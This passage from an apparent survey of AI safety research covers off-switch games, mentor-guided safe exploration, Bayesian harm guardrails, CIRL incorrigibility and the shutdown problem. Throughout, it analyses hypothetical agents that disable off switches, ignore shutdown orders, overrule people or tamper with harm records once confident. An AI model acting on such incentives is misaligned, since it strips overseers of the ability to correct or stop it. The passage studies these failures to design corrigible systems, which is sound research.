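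The mentor can also remove the protection by setting a precedent. If the mentor safely walks across a frozen lake in January, that rules out the model in which walking on the lake ends all reward, and the agent may then cross in April. A model in which only an April crossing ends all reward would still fit the data, but models with such specific exceptions typically have lower prior probabilities, so they enter the set only if β is higher.

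### What the agent would take to compute

No computer can run this agent exactly as defined, because computing the probability of any one model requires a sum over infinitely many models, and the value of a plan depends on an infinite future. Cohen and Hutter approximate the agent with an algorithm that checks models in order of prior probability until it has determined which belong in the set, and plans far enough ahead that later rewards hardly matter.

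The approximation is still far too slow except with very simple lists of models. With a discount factor of 0.99 and an accuracy of 0.01, it looks 459 steps ahead. If each step has two possible actions, two observations and three rewards, it must consider more than 10⁴⁹⁵ possible futures. In practice, the agent is a target for faster methods to approximate, and those methods would need their own evidence of safety.

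*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) proves a stronger performance result for a related agent, whose regret relative to the best available mentor grows more slowly than time. The agent's reward-seeking part also doesn't trigger any given simple event until a mentor has. The agent relies on a universal Bayesian prior, and the paper leaves computable approximations to future work.

### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

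*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses a measure of distance between situations instead of Bayesian beliefs. In each round, the agent sees an input described by n numbers and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, but the agent never observes this probability. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities over all rounds, and its regret is the mentor's overall chance minus its own.

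Without further assumptions, an agent that asks for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. To prove this, Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs into many sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose a million inputs fall evenly across 10,000 sections and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, and about 450,000 of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong guess causes a catastrophe with probability at most 1 in 20,000, but the chance that none of them does is about 1 in 77,000.

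Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, local generalisation, is that an action the mentor took in a similar situation is worse than the mentor's action in the current one by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, meaning that it has finite Littlestone dimension or, if the inputs aren't too concentrated, finite VC dimension. Both dimensions measure how freely the policies in a class can assign different actions to different situations.

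The agent keeps a weight for each policy in an approximation of this class and reduces the weight when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It uses the weights to choose a policy, but before following it, the agent looks for an earlier question where the input was close to the current one and the mentor took the action the policy now proposes. If it finds none, it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random and uses the answers to correct the weights. Learning the policy limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits how dangerous each can be.

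As the number of rounds T grows, regret falls as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The share of rounds with a question therefore approaches zero, but slowly if inputs have many dimensions. A 2025 sequel improved the second rate. These are the figures for a million rounds, before constants and logarithmic factors:

| Numbers describing each input | Extra risk, 2024 | Questions, 2024 | Extra risk, 2025 | Questions, 2025 |
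|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 0.03 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 370,000 | 0.18 | 180,000 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 720,000 | 0.53 | 530,000 |

With ten numbers per input, both methods would still ask in more than half of the rounds.

The sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), adds ordinary rewards and lets actions change the agent's future permanently. Its "Heaven or Hell" problem shows why an agent needs some outside help. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and without prior knowledge the agent can't tell which is which until it tries one.

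They object to performance results like Cohen and Hutter's because these count an agent as successful after it enters Hell, where no policy could do better. They instead measure regret by starting the agent and the mentor in the same state and letting each follow its own path, so an irreversible mistake keeps adding to regret. They prove that both regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time, even with infinitely many states and no resets. They believe this is the first such guarantee for problems of this kind.

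### Rejecting actions that a plausible theory calls harmful

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a set of plausible theories to check an agent's actions rather than to plan them. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action will cause harm. A guardrail rejects the action if the highest of these probabilities exceeds a limit.

To form the set, the guardrail ranks theories by their current probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. In the earlier example, an α of 0.05 keeps A, B and C, and an α of 0.02 also keeps D. If α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, the true theory stays in the set at every step with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as it stays, the highest estimate is never below the true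 probability of harm. This guarantee holds even if the agent's choices affect what data it sees.

If the data are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the guardrail can use only the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. After enough data, the harm this theory predicts is also at least as high as the true harm, but the theorem doesn't establish how much data is needed.

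Bengio and colleagues tested both guardrails on 10,000 short simulated games. The agent chose among ten options, whose average rewards depended on a hidden pattern of ten binary digits. Any reward above a limit caused an explosion and ended the game, so seeking reward conflicted with safety. Otherwise the game ended after 25 steps or when the guardrail rejected every option.

The guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so both explosions and rewards were rare. When α was close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Intermediate values did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averaged the harm estimates over all theories. The guardrail based on a single theory was about as restrictive as the one with a low α, although the game did not meet that guardrail's assumptions.

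The guarantee applies only when α is very small, which makes the guardrail more restrictive. All 1,024 patterns were equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. With large α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. Even a guardrail that knew the true pattern allowed many explosions when each action was allowed a risk of up to 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk would cause at least one explosion in 93% of games.

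Bengio and colleagues leave open how to keep such a guardrail from being far too cautious, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour. They also discuss an agent that tampers with the records of harm. A theory of actual harm and a theory of recorded harm make the same predictions until the agent first tampers with the records, so data can't separate them before then. With a small enough α, the set is likely to contain both. If tampering is itself harmful under the first theory, the guardrail can reject the first attempt.

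### Situations unlike the data

An agent may ask rarely because it has learned what to do in the situations it usually meets, so its rare questions are weak evidence of what it will do elsewhere. Suppose an agent has handled inputs between 0 and 1 for a million rounds and then meets an input of 5. Plaut and colleagues' agent will ask, because it never switches off the distance check. Its questions became rare only because most inputs were close to earlier ones.

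This protection is only as good as the measure of distance. Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped just above 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would put spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm close together, and the agent might not ask about the second. A suitable measure would have to put them far apart.

Cohen and Hutter's agent has no check for unfamiliar inputs. Models that agree between 0 and 1 but differ at 5 keep the same relative probabilities however many inputs between 0 and 1 the agent sees. If the set contains several of these models, the agent's worst-case value may drop when it sees 5, which makes it more likely to call the mentor. If every model in the set makes the same wrong prediction, the agent acts without asking. Its protection therefore depends on the set including a model like μ_E, which the data could not rule out. Such a model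 is in the set only if the designer chose a suitable prior and a high enough β. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail depends on the prior and α in the same way.

Without a mentor, an agent can protect itself in unfamiliar situations only by declining to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has this option and starts with a policy that works well on familiar inputs but unpredictably on others. If the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, cautious learning can keep regret growing more slowly than time, although the bounds get worse if inputs far from the agent's experience are common. If every input is far from its experience, the agent has no safe way to learn where acting would help, and no algorithm can keep regret growing that slowly.

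## Deference to humans that fades as an agent learns their preferences

Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to a mentor who may know better how to act. A robot can also defer because it doesn't know what a person wants, and this reason weakens as it learns. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calculates how strong the reason is. Stuart Russell, a co-author, holds more broadly that uncertainty about human preferences, and the need to look to people for guidance, will keep AI systems safe (Quanta Magazine, 2020). The robot's uncertainty set contains possible human preferences, which it weighs by probability instead of planning for the worst case.

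### What asking is worth

In the off-switch game, a robot must decide whether to take an action whose value to a person is U. Its objective is to maximise that value, but it has only a probability distribution for U. It can act at once, bypassing the person (for example by disabling its off switch), which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait while the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

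A rational person allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting therefore yields U or 0, whichever is higher. Without asking, the best the robot can expect is E[U] from acting or 0 from switching itself off. The value of deferring is the difference:

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The benefit of leaving the off switch exposed is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This benefit comes entirely from the link between the person's decision and U. If lightning were as likely to switch the robot off as the person was, leaving the switch exposed to lightning would bring no benefit.

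Suppose the robot's belief about U is Gaussian, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If μ is positive, E[max(U, 0)] is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where φ is the standard normal density and Φ its cumulative probability. Subtracting μ, and using symmetry for negative μ, gives the value of deferring as

σφ(μ/σ) − |μ|Φ(−|μ|/σ).

Let μ be 1 and σ be 2 at the start, and let each observation of the person's behaviour give an estimate of U with a standard error of 2. If the estimates average 1, μ stays at 1 and σ falls to 2/√(n + 1) after n observations:

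| Observations | σ | Value of asking a perfect person | Value if she errs 5% of the time | Error rate at which the value reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.396 | 0.306 | 22% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.025 | 7% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.046 | 0.4% |

If asking carries a penalty of 0.01, the robot defers in the first two rows but not in the third. With a person who never makes mistakes, it stops asking after 11 observations, when σ drops below 0.58.

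### How human error turns the incentive round

The last two columns assume that the person makes the wrong decision with the same probability for every value of U. Each error reduces the payoff by |U|, so an error rate of ε lowers the value of asking by ε × E|U|. With a 5% error rate, this loss falls only from 0.090 in the first row to 0.050 in the third, while the benefit of asking a person who never errs falls from 0.396 to 0.004.

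Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of human error, in which the person errs mostly on close calls. She makes the wrong decision with probability 1/(1 + exp(|U|/β)). With β at 0.25, she is wrong 27% of the time when |U| is 0.25 but less than 2% of the time when it is 1. The three values in the table then become 0.378, 0.059 and −0.020. The last is negative, so the robot still eventually does better by not asking.

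The sign of the value distinguishes a robot that stops asking from one that resists. With a person who never errs, the value approaches zero from above, so a confident robot would gain almost nothing by asking but would have no reason to stop her from using the switch. With a person who errs 5% of the time, a working switch lowers the payoff of the robot in the third row by 0.046 on average, so the robot would disable the switch if doing so lowered its payoff by less.

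A robot can sensibly disobey a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But even a very reliable person may not be reliable enough for a confident robot to defer to. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives the example of a robot, Rob, that can book a hotel for Alice and believes the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking her first is worth 40.5 if her answers are always accurate. A misleading answer loses 41 on average, so asking stops being worthwhile once Alice misleads Rob more than 0.5/41 of the time, or about 1.2%. She might mislead him because of a bad connection, a lie or self-deception.

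### Confident and right, or confident and wrong

Two robots both believe that an action's value U has mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.5. For the first robot, the action is worth about 1. For the second, it is worth −3, because the robot has misunderstood what the person wants. Both calculate that asking the person is worth 0.004, so neither asks if asking lowers utility by 0.01. The first robot is right not to ask, but the second loses 3, which the person would have prevented. The formula gives the same answer for both because it depends only on the robot's belief about U.

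Hearing the person's answer may not help the second robot either. If it believes that she errs 5% of the time, it expects her to reject the action about 7% of the time and attributes 69% of those rejections to her mistakes. After a rejection, it still values the action at about 0.65, so it would go ahead if it could. A robot with σ = 2 would lower its estimate to −0.93 and stop.

A designer could keep σ artificially high, as a margin that doesn't shrink. If the confident robots behaved as though σ were 1, they would ask and would accept a rejection. Where σ = 0.5 is correct, this leads to a net loss of 0.006 per decision, since asking has a penalty of 0.01 and a benefit of 0.004. That loss may be worth accepting to protect against a confident mistake.

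In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the correct Bayesian posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced its usefulness more sharply when the robot had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too certain has less incentive to let an irrational person switch it off, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

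### When the robot has learned all it expects to learn

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies AI safety, objects that uncertainty gives a robot reason to learn from people but not to obey them. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains his objection and includes a short exchange with Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI).

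In its example, an AI considers three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer rushes to switch it off. That rules out the first theory and leaves the other two equally likely. If the right product scores 1 and the wrong one 0, a guess has an expected score of 0.5. If letting people switch it off and pursue their own goals has an expected score of 0.6, being switched off looks better than guessing. With a thousand equally likely theories, a guess would have an expected score of only 0.001, so being switched off would look better even if what people do is only weakly linked to what the AI values.

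Yudkowsky points out that the AI could also refuse to be switched off, find out which theory is right and then act on it. This is worth nearly 1, minus the value lost in finding out. It is better than being switched off unless that loss exceeds 0.4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the off-switch game leaves this option out, because the person's decision is the only source of information in their model. They warn that with other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide. In the first row of the table, with a 5% error rate, deferring is worth 1.306 in total. Disabling the switch and watching the person until U is known is worth 1.396 minus the utility lost by watching, so the robot prefers to disable the switch if that loss is less than 0.09. It can have this incentive while still very uncertain, because it expects to learn more later.

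How much this loss of deference matters depends on what goal the robot ends up with. If it learns people's actual preferences, its refusal to be switched off does little harm. If its goal is to make paperclips in people's favourite colour, it can learn the colour perfectly and still have the wrong goal. People would then need to switch it off, but the robot would no longer have the uncertainty that could make it cooperate.

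### Russell's replies

Russell replied that getting a machine to search for human values is real progress, even if success isn't guaranteed. He compared it to writing an algorithm for square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Yudkowsky agreed that a correct rule for learning preferences is almost certainly much simpler than the preferences themselves, but he denied that this helps with shutdown, because a machine with a faulty rule would act on whatever it had learned using that rule.

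Russell also maintained that the AI would in the end let people switch it off. He said the proposal must be understood as Bayesian reasoning that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually. In his book *Human Compatible*, he writes that the prior must give some probability, however small, to every logically possible human preference. The set then contains the true preferences from the start, and a robot with a broad prior needs much more evidence before it becomes confident.

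A broad prior doesn't protect against a wrong rule for interpreting behaviour. If the robot mistakes habits for preferences, more observations will make it more certain of the wrong preferences, as happened to the agents whose family of models didn't include the true one. A broad prior also doesn't determine how the robot handles the uncertainty that remains. If no possible observation could distinguish two sets of preferences, the robot averages over them and acts as though it had one fixed goal.

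Some facts about preferences may be hard to learn by watching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that a robot's belief in the true goal can have an upper limit below certainty. Suppose a person has one of two goals. Under the first, only tea is best. Under the second, tea and coffee are equally good, so she picks between them at random. If the robot starts with equal belief in each goal, seeing her pick tea raises its belief in the first only to two-thirds, even if she never errs. The remaining uncertainty gives the robot a reason to ask her only if her answer could distinguish the goals and the difference would change what it does.

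The robot's uncertainty would not vanish if the person's preferences kept changing. In the running example, suppose U drifts at random by a standard deviation of 0.2 between observations. Then σ never falls below about 0.62, and asking a person who never makes mistakes is always worth more than 0.01. But even a 2% error rate would make the robot prefer not to ask.

### An error that uncertainty does not cover

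*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that is uncertain about what a person wants and still ignores her order to stop. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot tries to maximise a reward that only the person knows.

The person's preferences depend on a number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to her, which is 2 if θ = 0 and −50 if θ = 1. A safe action is always worth 1. The robot doesn't know θ, but it assigns the correct probability to each value. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. The faulty robot therefore prefers the risky action whatever θ is.

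The fault and θ = 1 coincide in 5% of cases. These cases lower the person's expected result by 2.5, more than the other cases can add, so her overall expected result is at best about −1.05. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot ignores it. In the off-switch game's terms, U is positive under every hypothesis the robot considers, so it expects no benefit from deferring. Uncertainty about θ can't correct the error, because the error affects both values of θ.

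Carey argues that such faults are realistic. Exact Bayesian reasoning over every possible world and set of values is intractable, so designers have to use approximations, any of which may contain a bug. He objects to an off switch that works only if the prior and the reward function are free of critical errors, because an off switch is most useful when something else has failed.

### Robots that learn to overrule orders

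In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied how a robot's obedience changes over many decisions. In each round, a person orders a robot to take one of several actions. The robot uses all her orders so far to estimate her preferences, then takes the action that looks best under that estimate, whether or not she ordered it.

"Should Robots be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that a robot with a correct model of a person, acting on its average estimate of her preferences, does at least as well as one that always obeys her. The robot obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. As its estimate converges to her true preferences, it comes to follow her orders only when they are the best ones.

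In the simulations, each of 10 actions had 10 features, and the person's preferences were weights on those features. She ordered each action with a probability proportional to exp(value/2). By a rough calculation, such a person gives the best order a little under half the time. A robot that had learned her preferences perfectly would therefore overrule more than half of her orders, to her benefit. The simulated robot's obedience fell over time, while its advantage over a blindly obedient robot rose to the maximum possible. The paper shows both results only in plots.

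The result changes when the robot's model leaves out a feature that the person cares about. Suppose a robot scores three routes on speed and comfort, and one route falls halfway between the other two on both. No weighting of speed and comfort makes that route the best, so the robot treats an order to take it as a mistake. But the person may have chosen it because it avoids a school. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed too little and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than a blindly obedient one, so designers can err on the side of including too many features.

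Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for whether a robot's list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys its first ten orders. For each one, it estimates the person's preferences from that order alone, by maximum likelihood, and checks whether it would have obeyed if it had acted on that estimate. A robot with a complete list should find that it nearly always would have. If the robot often finds that it would not have, it keeps obeying permanently. Robots with missing features did better with this test than without it, and robots with complete lists did no worse.

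This test is one way to tell whether a robot's confidence is justified, because it checks the model against orders instead of relying on σ. It can miss some errors, though. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The robot predicts the person's orders perfectly, so it passes the test, but then it takes the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot ignores shutdown orders permanently.

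### When each side knows something different

A robot may have reason not to defer even if the person is rational and both want the same thing. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that is about to run code to delete files. The code suits either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of the operating system. Only the user knows which version she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code yields 0:

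| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, which yields 1 on average. The pair can raise the average to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75, if the assistant runs code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for 2.0. The user can then infer from being asked that the code is for 2.0. However, a quarter of the time the assistant runs code that fails harmlessly and that a fully informed user would have stopped.

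Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of her version number. When she can see the whole number, the best assistant runs one kind of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the assistant one more possible message to send before acting can also change it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

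Neither result requires a mistake, because the best pair of strategies includes less human control. The assistant can always defer without any loss if the user already knows everything it knows, or if it can tell her all of it.

### Robots that do not maximise expected value

The argument that learning can't hurt assumes that the robot maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts both assumptions. A designer may want a robot that gives extra weight to bad outcomes or that works with a set of probabilities. Such robots sometimes avoid free information because it might mislead them. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, and a robot that gives any probability to updating incorrectly has reason to refuse information in some situations.

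Under the max-min rule, whether the robot defers depends on what it is pessimistic about. If the person never makes mistakes, waiting yields the higher of U and 0 under every model, so a pessimistic robot defers too. But suppose σ is 1 and the robot knows only that her error rate is between 0 and 10%. Asking would gain 0.025 at a 5% error rate but lose 0.033 at 10%, so pessimism about her reliability leads the robot to act without asking.

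Neth concludes that strong assumptions give a theorem that may not apply to real machines, while weak ones allow a robot that refuses to defer. He adds that the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly the right goal. If people sometimes send misleading signals, designers have to specify the right prior instead, which may be just as hard.

### Theorems and present systems

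Hadfield-Menell and colleagues and Garber and colleagues derive their results for idealised agents that make one decision and calculate exactly. Milli and colleagues add simulations in which a formula generates the human's orders. Carey and Neth argue from constructed examples. None of these works measures whether current AI systems defer more when they are less certain of what people want. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to rules such as maximising expected utility.

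*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports a related doubt that the usual training of neural networks offers no natural place to build in uncertainty about a goal. Russell replied that this is a problem only for systems based on deep learning, and that other designs exist. Engineers have inferred goals from behaviour on a real machine by recording a skilled helicopter pilot's flights and using them to set parameters for an autopilot. That tested learning from a person, but not whether the machine would let the pilot stop it.

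### Grounding deference in something else

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes a definition from Soares and colleagues, under which a machine is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, even though rational agents have incentives to resist by default. Several proposals try to make a machine corrigible without relying on its uncertainty, so that its cooperation need not fade as it learns.

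The simplest fix is to hard-code the response to a shutdown command. In Carey's example, the person can then order the safe action first and shutdown second. She gets 1 from a working robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can, and the expected loss returns. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working robot seek shutdown, which yields 0.

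Another option is to give the robot, on shutdown, exactly the reward it expects from continuing. Carey found that a simple version of this restores the 0.9 if avoiding the switch slightly reduces the robot's reward. It fails if avoiding the switch brings even a slight gain, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts. He therefore recommends a small shutdown module with code that engineers can verify, in a robot that has some incentive to keep the module even when the rest of its design contains errors. He considers this feasible but does not construct such a robot.

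*The shutdown problem* (2024) proves that the difficulty is general. An agent that meets a few harmless-looking conditions will often try to keep people from pressing its shutdown button, or to get the button pressed, even when this sets back its other goals. A solution has to break at least one of those conditions. One proposal is an agent that has preferences only between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time. It would not prefer a later shutdown to an earlier one, however sure it was of what people want.
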